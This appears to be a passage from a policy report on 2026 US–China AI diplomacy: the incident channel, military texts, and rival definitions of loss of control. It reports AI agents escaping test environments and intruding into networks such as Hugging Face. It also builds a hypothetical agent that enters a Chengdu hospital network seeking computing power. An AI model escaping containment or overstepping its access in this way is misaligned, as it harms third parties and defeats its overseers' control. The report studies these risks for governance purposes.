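On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin released a joint declaration in Shenzhen reaffirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". According to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), they also agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația de a participa la summitul* (2026) describes the dialogue as covering strategic stability, international security and cooperation on energy. Neither account mentions AI. If Russia had promised to keep nuclear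 weapons under human control, reporters would probably have noticed.

### The next dialogue and the G20 in Miami

By late November, the deadline for the follow-up to the September agreement was close. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri wrote in the Chinese publication Caixin that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A caption beside his article still described the dialogue as due that month, so the presidents' meeting apparently hadn't counted as the promised session. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date. That was the day after American Thanksgiving, an awkward time for a delegation from Washington.

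It is uncertain whether the session took place. No readout from either government had surfaced by early December, but a few days of silence proves little, since the Chinese defence ministry took ten days to comment on the military crisis talks earlier that month. The lack of an American text on Shenzhen likewise proves little.

Trump and Xi could next meet at the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December at Trump's golf resort near Miami. Trump told Fox News that Xi plans to come, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Realitatea reports that on another occasion he said only that China would be represented in some form. If Xi attends, it will be the presidents' fourth meeting of the year.

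The announced themes are cutting regulation, energy security and new technologies. AI fits under the last of these, but the aim of cutting regulation may make the summit an unlikely place to agree on new rules. Trade will also take up some of the presidents' time, because their tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027, less than four weeks after the summit. In the last week of November, Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

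The two governments could still settle a good deal in Miami with little text. One written sentence would make what Bessent said in his interview a commitment, and a short list of examples would set a threshold for using the channel.

### Whether this is a military channel

Economic officials lead the dialogue, not military ones. The US Treasury secretary heads the American side, and his counterpart runs China's economic policy. The first session was part of a round of trade talks, and China's commerce ministry expected to handle the follow-up under the same trade mechanism. The two governments have kept their work on military crisis communications separate from the dialogue.

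There are reasonable arguments for leaving the AI talks with the Treasury. Bessent already manages much of the relationship with China and can speak for the president, which a technical official could not do. Companies own the systems most likely to escape, so an economic official is at least as natural a contact as a general. Military talks are also easily interrupted, as happened in late 2024.

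But trade talks are not very stable either. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Complaints about such restrictions helped cause the Geneva talks to fail. If the truce fails in January, an AI dialogue that depends on the trade mechanism could end too, at a time when the two governments would most need a way to explain an accident to each other.

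An incident could also reach a military network. If it affected nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure, Sisson thought both leaders should be told quickly. A Treasury channel could do this, but only if the person receiving the message knows whom to contact at any hour. EconoTimes noted in mid-November that public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert.

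The military understanding Bessent described concerns what armed forces do, but Bessent, a finance minister, is so far its only public source. Neither country's defence ministry appears to have publicly adopted it.

### Whether the talks name loss of control

The next table applies the three questions from the start of this reference to each stage of the talks.

| Stage | Which system? | Which failure? | What commitment? |
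|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, 2023 | Advanced AI systems, in the American readout | None specified | Government talks |
| Geneva, 2024 | AI in general | Misuse, in the American readout | None |
| September 2026, both texts | AI in general | Unspecified "incidents" and "risks" | A dialogue and a channel |
| Bessent's speech, 10 November 2026 | AI in general; advanced models for the testing | Serious incidents; misunderstanding between the two countries | An expected exchange of testing practices |
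| Bessent on Shenzhen | Military AI | Machines taking major military actions alone | An oral understanding |
| Xi in Shenzhen, Chinese readout | AI in general | Safety risks; by implication, AI that humans don't control | Communication and coordination |

The only wording that both governments have published is broad enough to include loss of control but does not name it. The term "AI incident" would clearly cover an agent that evades its developers, but also a fraud committed with a chatbot.

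Each government on its own has come closer than that to naming loss of control. Xi's sentence passes the test of removing the weapon because it mentions no weapon, and it names human control as what would be lost. It arguably meets the lower standard for naming loss of control, although a strict reader could object that it is a slogan and that "human control" may partly mean control by regulators. Bessent's speech of 10 November contains a rough American equivalent. Along with testing advanced models before their release, he expected the two sides to exchange practices "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He was speaking of the technology in general, in a speech about shared risks, and did not mention weapons there.

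The two statements are so similar that a joint sentence seems achievable, and both countries accepted one before in the Bletchley Declaration. The obstacle may be on the American side, because the president had called existential fears a conspiracy and would have had to sign a statement that seemed to express them. The word "incidents" avoids this difficulty. Its vagueness probably made the agreement possible, and it will also let each government decide alone whether the word applies when something goes wrong.

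Bessent has shown how that could go badly, because an official who assumes that AI attacks are Chinese will be slow to recognise an accident. He told CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models, and that the best defence was for American companies to stay at the frontier. He may have had deliberate attacks in mind, but agents from an American company had broken into Hugging Face four months earlier, and another had entered an Australian government website.

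### An agent in a hospital network

Suppose an agent being tested by an American company escapes its test environment and enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu. Nobody instructed it to. While it looks for computing power, the hospital's records system fails, and doctors have to postpone operations for a day. The Chinese authorities trace the traffic to servers in the United States.

The published terms give the two governments a channel they could use and a dialogue in which they could discuss the case afterwards. The terms would not require any of the following:

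- that the company report the escape to Washington
- that Washington warn Beijing, or do so within a certain time
- that either government identify the developer, share the agent's logs or help to shut it down
- that Beijing reply, or wait for an explanation before it retaliates

The United States and China agreed in September to establish the channel, but neither has announced that it is working, so it may not be available yet.

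The case is almost exactly Chan's example, so it would probably count as an incident under any test the governments adopt. If the agent had only copied some files and left, it would meet Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's. If it did not count, China would learn of the intrusion weeks later from its own investigators and would have little reason to believe it had been an accident.

Bessent's military understanding would not apply to the intrusion, because no armed force had decided anything. It might apply to the response, since a person would have to be involved if Chinese officers considered a major operation in return. That person could still be wrong about who had attacked the hospital, and the understanding would not correct that mistake.

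The case is harder with the countries reversed. Some leading Chinese models, such as Kimi K3, are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Someone unknown to Beijing could run an agent built on one from a computer in a third country, and that agent could break into an Ohio hospital's network. If each side is supposed to warn the other about "its models", it is unclear whether this one still counts as China's. Beijing couldn't give a prompt warning anyway, because it wouldn't know about the break-in until the Americans called. It could at most answer quickly and say what it knows about the model.

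Each government could promise to alert the other as soon as it learns that an AI system run from its territory is acting on the other's networks and that the system's operators did not intend this or cannot stop it. This modest rule would cover the Chengdu case and part of the Ohio one, and it would give officials a threshold that doesn't depend on how much damage has occurred. The two countries would also have named loss of control in an agreed text.

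## Why the texts differ and whether military silence matters

The table applies the three questions about system, failure and commitment to the main text of each case, and includes the Bletchley Declaration for comparison. The Security Council did not agree on any text about AI, so its row describes speeches.

| Text | Which system? | Which failure? | What commitment? | Loss of control of general-purpose AI named? |
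|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Nuclear command, with or without AI | Reduced human control over nuclear systems; technical error | A non-binding demand, published policies, further talks | No |
| Resolution 80/57, 2025 | Autonomous weapons | Escalation, miscalculation, spread to armed groups | Encouragement to keep talking | No |
| Resolution 80/58, 2025 | Military AI | Loss of human control, only by reference to a UN report | Three days of informal exchanges | No |
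| NATO strategy summary, 2024 | Military AI, including frontier models | Misuse by adversaries; unspecified "safety concerns" | Faster adoption, testing, monitoring | No |
| US declaration, February 2023 | All military AI | Unintended behaviour | A voluntary rule that armed forces can deactivate their systems | Close, without the term |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, 2026 | Military AI; AGI in a separate paragraph | Loss of control, bias, miscalculation, escalation | Voluntary testing, training and record-keeping | No, though the phrase appears |
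| Security Council debate, September 2026 | Frontier AI | Misuse and loss of control | None | Yes, by individual speakers |
| US–China texts, September 2026 | AI in general | Unspecified "risks" and "incidents" | A dialogue and an incident channel | No, though the wording could include it |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Frontier general-purpose AI | Misuse and "issues of control" | Research and further talks | Yes, on the lower bar |

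Of the texts that governments agreed on, only the Bletchley Declaration names the loss of control of general-purpose AI. A broader agenda doesn't reliably lead to more specific wording about risks. The United States and China wrote about AI in general, but they described what could go wrong more vaguely than the General Assembly did when it wrote about AI in nuclear command. Mandates, attendees, disagreement over terms, and rivalry each explain some of the differences.

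### Mandates

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons are the clearest case of a mandate determining what is discussed. The experts work under a convention on particular weapons, and their task is to draft rules for autonomous ones. A paragraph on a company's escaped software agents would have been outside the group's remit. The UN's split between military and civilian AI limits the First Committee in a similar but weaker way.

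The A Coruña summit also had a military mandate, but that doesn't explain why the governments' text never connects AGI with human control. The organisers devoted the first plenary session to "The Frontier Challenge: Artificial General Intelligence (AGI), Agentics, and Human Control", according to the programme published by REAIM (2026). So they thought that frontier AI belonged on a military agenda, and the governments could have made the same connection without changing the summit's purpose.

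A broad mandate doesn't guarantee that a dialogue will name loss of control, though a narrow one can keep the subject out. The purpose of the US–China dialogue is to discuss the risks and benefits of AI, with no restriction to weapons, and the two governments still named no particular failure.

### Participants

Officers and diplomats know how crises escalate and what the laws of war require, but they are less likely to know how a model behaved in recent tests. When the Security Council heard about loss of control in September 2026, the warnings came mostly from an AI researcher and two heads of AI companies.

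At the US–China talks in Geneva in May 2024, one side sent technical experts and the other sent diplomats. In the Brookings Institution commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame this mismatch for the conversation's drift towards politics and trade.

The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) cites four people who were there as saying that the Americans raised the danger of runaway AI, and that the Chinese delegation dismissed it as academic before turning to export controls. The newspaper doesn't identify the four, and their account favours the American side. Still, it is good evidence that officials discussed loss of control in a meeting whose published summaries omit it, so they may also have discussed it in military talks whose readouts don't mention it.

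Even when the right people are present, officials may not name loss of control. The American and Chinese representatives at the Security Council heard the same briefings as everyone else, but their reported remarks didn't name it.

Government officials can also write a useful sentence without developers. The best clause in any of the military texts, on deactivating systems that show unintended behaviour, comes from the State Department, which almost certainly adapted it from Pentagon language. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) quotes a definition of "AI governability" that contains the clause word for word. It also quotes a Pentagon principle on well-defined uses that reappears in the department's declaration. Officials who write such rules mostly need developers to tell them how a system might get round them.

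### The meaning of "loss of control"

The glossary comes from an unofficial dialogue that Brookings runs with the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University. Its American and Chinese experts write parallel glossaries so that each side can see what the other means. They reached no consensus on "loss of control", according to Kyle Chan of Brookings, who is quoted in a New York Times story that Nigeria's News Times ran as *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race?* (2026).

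The American experts define loss of control as a situation in which "humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system". They list possible causes, including misalignment and a capability for deception, self-improvement and self-replication.

The Chinese definition is in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), written by Li Qiang, a scholar of military law. Li concedes that Chinese literature has no established definition for AI. He proposes that control is lost if a system "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives", or if people can't effectively supervise it and intervene.

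The part about supervision is close to the American definition. The part about objectives is far wider, because it would include the misaligned agent that ignored a moved coin, even though anyone could have switched it off. Li also includes a case that American experts would call misuse, in which extremists learn from an AI model how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. In that case knowledge escapes control, though the AI may be working exactly as instructed. Two delegations could therefore promise to prevent loss of control and mean different dangers.

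They would still have some common ground. Li quotes a scenario from China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in which AI acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humanity for control. A system could do the rest without becoming self-aware, but otherwise an American safety researcher would recognise the danger.

The framework also helps interpret Xi Jinping's wording. In a passage on risks to the survival and development of humanity, it calls for ensuring that "AI is always under human control", nearly the same phrase Xi used in Shanghai and Shenzhen. This makes it more likely that he meant to include AI escaping its operators' control, and not just companies evading regulation. It isn't proof, because leaders do repeat slogans without their original context.

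Disagreement over meaning fits the US–China texts of September, in which neither government defined a risk or an incident, but it doesn't fit the Bletchley Declaration. Diplomats often agree on a phrase because each of them can read it differently. Both governments accepted the declaration's phrase about control and human intent without agreeing on definitions, and the REAIM states endorsed the words "loss of control" without explaining who would lose control of what.

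The lack of a definition better explains the weak commitments. A government can deplore loss of control in a preamble without defining it precisely, but it needs a precise definition before it can promise to report every case within a day. Jeffrey Ding, who studies US–China competition in AI at George Washington University, told the New York Times that cooperation is harder without a "clear and harmonised view on what problem we're trying to tackle".

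### Rivalry and secrecy

Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, who supports engagement, said that many Chinese scholars, especially those in the security and defence communities, distrust American intentions. They point out that Trump was loosening restrictions on AI at home while Americans talked to them about safety.

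The suspicion has some basis. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wanted the talks to produce safety agreements placing "some constraints on China's development of AI" and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. McGuire described only the American constraints as modest, and a Chinese official could fairly ask why.

Rivalry also affects which dangers governments discuss. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a protocol to keep AI models away from "non-state actors". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) interprets this as a shift from military competition to a threat that both sides could accept as shared. That seems right, because keeping AI from terrorists requires neither government to admit a weakness. But loss of control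 would most likely begin at one of their own companies, and a serious discussion of it would involve how well those companies contain unreleased models.

AUKUS fits this explanation poorly. The three partners trust each other enough to share nuclear submarine technology, yet their defence ministers didn't mention AI at all. Secrecy doesn't explain the omission well either, because their own security agencies have issued frank guidance.

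Rivals have also agreed on more sensitive matters. Biden and Xi's 2024 statement in Lima was about nuclear weapons, which both states guard more closely than chatbots. According to *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia*, a report in the Slovak newspaper Pravda, the White House version had a second sentence about carefully considering the potential risks of military AI and developing it prudently and responsibly.

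The timing of the new talks is another problem for the explanation. Sullivan said he had urged Trump's team to continue the dialogue and that they didn't seem very interested at first. According to the Los Angeles Times, their attitude changed in spring 2026 because of Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company didn't release it to the public. The United States and China were no less competitive in May 2026 than a year earlier, but officials had seen a specific danger, and that was enough to make them consider a channel.

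### Whether defence ministries have considered the risk

Congress has made it difficult for the US defence department to overlook the problem. At least for the United States, that weakens the simpler explanation that military texts are silent because nobody in the defence ministries has thought about it.

The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defence authorization act, required the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. Its other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, so the committee is made up of people who run the department rather than outside experts.

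The committee has to write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must also forecast how frontier models and agents could lead to AGI, and assess what adversaries are doing. Its most relevant duty is to develop a strategy for general-purpose AI that assesses how commanders would maintain oversight, including "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence".

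Congress doesn't use the words "loss of control" or "misalignment", and misuse is the only failure it names outright in the strategy. It also wants human decision-making preserved only "to the extent practical". But a requirement to consider whether people can override general-purpose AI comes close to, and arguably meets, the lower bar for naming loss of control. No military text agreed between states links human override to general-purpose AI so directly.

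A law shows what Congress wanted the department to consider, which may be more than the department has considered. In the legal commentary *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found no public material by 30 June showing whether the committee existed or had met. The department doesn't have to announce either, so the lack of public material isn't evidence that it missed the deadline. The larger concern in the commentary is resources. Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, and busy members may pass the work to subordinates who write whatever satisfies the law. The committee might meet only three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027. The unclassified part of that report will be public and should be the best evidence yet of what the department thinks about controlling advanced AI.

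In a January 2026 memo on AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If "alignment" has its usual meaning in AI, he had considered misalignment and decided to accept some of it. But the word could also mean agreement among the Defense Department's many offices. Basumallik and colleagues quote the memo to show how strongly the department favours speed, and either reading supports that.

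Another section of the same act requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028. A system counts as "major" only if it has at least 500 users a year and isn't used solely for research, development or testing. Basumallik and colleagues worry that this excludes some of the most powerful systems. The Hugging Face intrusion supports their concern, because an internal research model that OpenAI was testing did most of the damage, and a Pentagon model of that kind wouldn't count as major.

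The department is also short of staff for this work. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that the office the Pentagon put in charge of responsible AI in 2022 had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

Ignorance is a poor explanation for American military silence, because the Pentagon's National Security Agency helped write the Five Eyes guidance on misaligned agents, and Congress has ordered the department's leaders to study AGI. A lack of priority explains the silence better. Ignorance could still explain silence elsewhere, because comparable evidence from other defence ministries is thin.

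### What unofficial dialogues have put forward

Scholars and former officials can discuss loss of control without committing anyone. Brookings and Tsinghua held 14 rounds of their dialogue between October 2019 and June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

The participants' interests seem to have widened over time. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, from April 2024, focused on "AI-enabled military systems". At a round in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms for AI risks and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Li's paper on loss of control followed that December. Three weeks later, the American team added one more term to its own glossary, probably "loss of control".

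The American glossary also has an entry for an "out of control AI-powered military crisis", which connects the concerns of the safety researchers and the officers. Such a crisis can take two forms. A fault in a military AI system may set off a chain reaction that governments can't stop quickly, or at all. Or governments may use military AI in conditions where they can't tell which of their own actions will escalate a conflict, or whether the other side is escalating on purpose.

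Both forms begin with an "AI-powered military asset", so the definition excludes agents that escape from a company. That is unfortunate, because such agents would create uncertainty about the other side's intentions.

Brookings (2025) credits the dialogue with some influence on governments. At an event that January, it noted with pride that participants had agreed on keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions before Biden and Xi endorsed the principle in Lima. The order of events suggests influence, but the United States had already made the same promise in 2022, so any influence would have been mainly on the Chinese side. MacCarthy and Schonander think both governments already held the policy and negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

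Participants in other informal meetings had proposed an emergency hotline for AI accidents before May 2026, according to the New York Times. The governments agreed on an incident channel four months later. Here too, nobody has shown that the governments got the idea from the scholars, and a hotline is a fairly obvious proposal.

In *Ahead of Beijing*, three Americans, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), describe raising loss of control on a trip to Shanghai and Beijing from 22 to 28 April. Their definition of the risk, that AI systems become too autonomous and capable for people to reliably oversee and correct, does not involve weapons. They spoke at two conferences and held private discussions with researchers, officials and people from industry.

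Mark Beall, a former director of AI strategy at a Pentagon AI centre, drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint. Karson Elmgren, a researcher, explained technical ways to supervise complex systems, such as layers of monitoring, interpretability research and using AI to help oversee AI. Steven Kelly, a former FBI agent and White House official, presented a method his institute had adapted from intelligence work. Analysts decide in advance which signs would precede a surprise attack, then watch for them. Kelly's institute wants to do the same for loss of control, so that governments notice the warning signs before a crisis.

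Kelly's method is the most useful of the three for officials because they can use it before they have settled how likely the danger is. They could also compare lists of warning signs without revealing which signs they had seen.

Kelly and colleagues returned convinced that there was a basis for structured dialogue, but their account gives little evidence for this. They don't report what any Chinese participant said about loss of control or whether anyone from the armed forces took part. Their account does show that Americans with security backgrounds could raise the subject at a Chinese university forum and be heard politely, some weeks before the two presidents agreed to official talks.

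Such meetings can be politically risky. When Senator Bernie Sanders brought Chinese and American researchers together in Washington, Bessent criticised him for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". Within months, Bessent was leading the official talks with China. Ding thought the Beijing summit's most important outcome might be a signal that cooperation on AI was acceptable.

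Chinese scholars have pressed for official talks too. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that at Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving them. It adds that such experts don't speak for the government, though they help shape the debate.

### The case for using military and security channels

Few writers on US–China talks want defence ministries to lead on loss of control. Their published disagreement is mostly about whether governments should prepare together for an AI crisis or begin with a technical exchange. The arguments still apply to military channels, because preparing for crises is a large part of their purpose.

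The Center for American Progress paper *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), by Adam Conner, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz, makes the more ambitious proposal. Loss of control would be the main subject of the September talks. The Americans would open with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face incident and take questions from the Chinese. The two sides would then set up an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns, agree on what counts as a genuine security threat, and create a working group on slowing AI development if necessary. The presidents would finish with a joint statement of concern about misalignment and loss of control.

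The governments adopted the phone in some form and agreed to meet again. They published no definition of a threat or statement of concern. The proposal doesn't specify who should answer the phone, which matters if the call concerns a military network.

Armed forces already have people on duty at all hours and procedures for explaining accidents. American and Chinese officers regularly review how their ships and aircraft behaved in encounters with each other. Officers would also advise their leaders on whether an intrusion was an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, found it unclear how either government would assure the other that it wasn't attacking if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. Officers would need that assurance most, and a message sent to a finance ministry might reach them late.

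CBS News reported that the two countries agreed at the September summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, but nothing obvious prevents the drafters from adding a sentence about AI incidents.

Officers could also work out what an AI crisis would look like, since armed forces regularly run exercises of this kind. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council complained that nobody had concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start a war, and told VOA that "we should do this homework before paying a terrible price".

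### The case against, and the replies

Secrecy is the most obvious drawback. An officer who reports an intrusion by an escaped AI agent may reveal which networks his side watches and how quickly it notices trouble. Defence ministries usually classify such information, and a classified warning can't be sent to a rival.

However, a useful warning needs only a few facts: what the activity is, that nobody ordered it, and what the sender is doing to stop it. Civilian channels also involve secrets that need protecting, because the model belongs to a company.

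A more serious objection is that officers have to assume the worst and plan for deception. A government that had launched a cyberattack could falsely claim that one of its models had escaped. If Jiang is right that Chinese defence experts are among the most suspicious of American motives, a military channel would deliver even a true report of an escape to some of the people least inclined to believe it.

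Conner, Murphy and Fritz argue that the two countries need only mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. A rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule, and the party probably fears an American company's model more than a Chinese one. This is a plausible guess about the party's thinking. But self-interest only gives Beijing a reason to listen to a warning. Chinese officers would need evidence to believe it, such as the agent's logs or proof that the developer was shutting the agent down.

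The shortage of technical staff is the easiest objection to document and probably the easiest to fix. The Pentagon's responsible AI office was mostly empty in early 2026, and a duty officer can't judge whether an agent's behaviour looks accidental. MacCarthy and Schonander want each country to send both senior officials and technical experts, to avoid repeating the Geneva mismatch. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo suggests the channel's technical staff could work through existing AI safety institutes. The defence department could also borrow staff from the National Security Agency, which evidently has some people who understand misaligned agents.

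MacCarthy and Schonander object more broadly that any crisis mechanism is too ambitious for now. They reject Triolo's idea of red lines for matters such as cyber operations and autonomous military escalation. They propose that specialists from both governments meet often and share their methods, without making either side's precautions depend on the other's. Their first list of risks includes hacking, weapons of mass destruction and unreliable output, but not loss of control, although they would discuss alignment and techniques that "keep AI models within safe environments" as ways of reducing the listed risks.

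The paper came out on 14 July 2026, a week before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident. By the end of September the two governments had agreed on an incident channel, so the paper was too pessimistic about what was possible. Its advice about staffing and patience has held up better, since the channel has no published threshold or named staff and is not yet much of a crisis mechanism. The paper's plan also allows for such a mechanism, because it suggests a possible commitment to get in touch between meetings when something urgent happens.

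The objections are good reasons for defence ministries not to lead on loss of control. The systems most likely to escape control belong to companies, and most of the experts are civilians. Officers who suspect each other are poorly placed to agree on a definition. It is not a flaw that loss of control is missing from the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons or from the AUKUS ministers' talks on submarines.

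The objections to giving armed forces two limited tasks are much weaker. The first is to make sure they can stop the general-purpose AI they use, which no civilian body can do for them. The State Department's clause of February 2023 is a reasonable start. The second is to be ready for a warning about someone else's AI. If the American and Chinese armed forces sign their memorandum without mentioning this, that omission will matter more than any other in the military texts, because the officers on the line between them may have to decide within hours whether an intrusion was an attack. One sentence in the memorandum would be enough to require those officers to accept messages from the AI channel and pass them to whoever is advising on a response.
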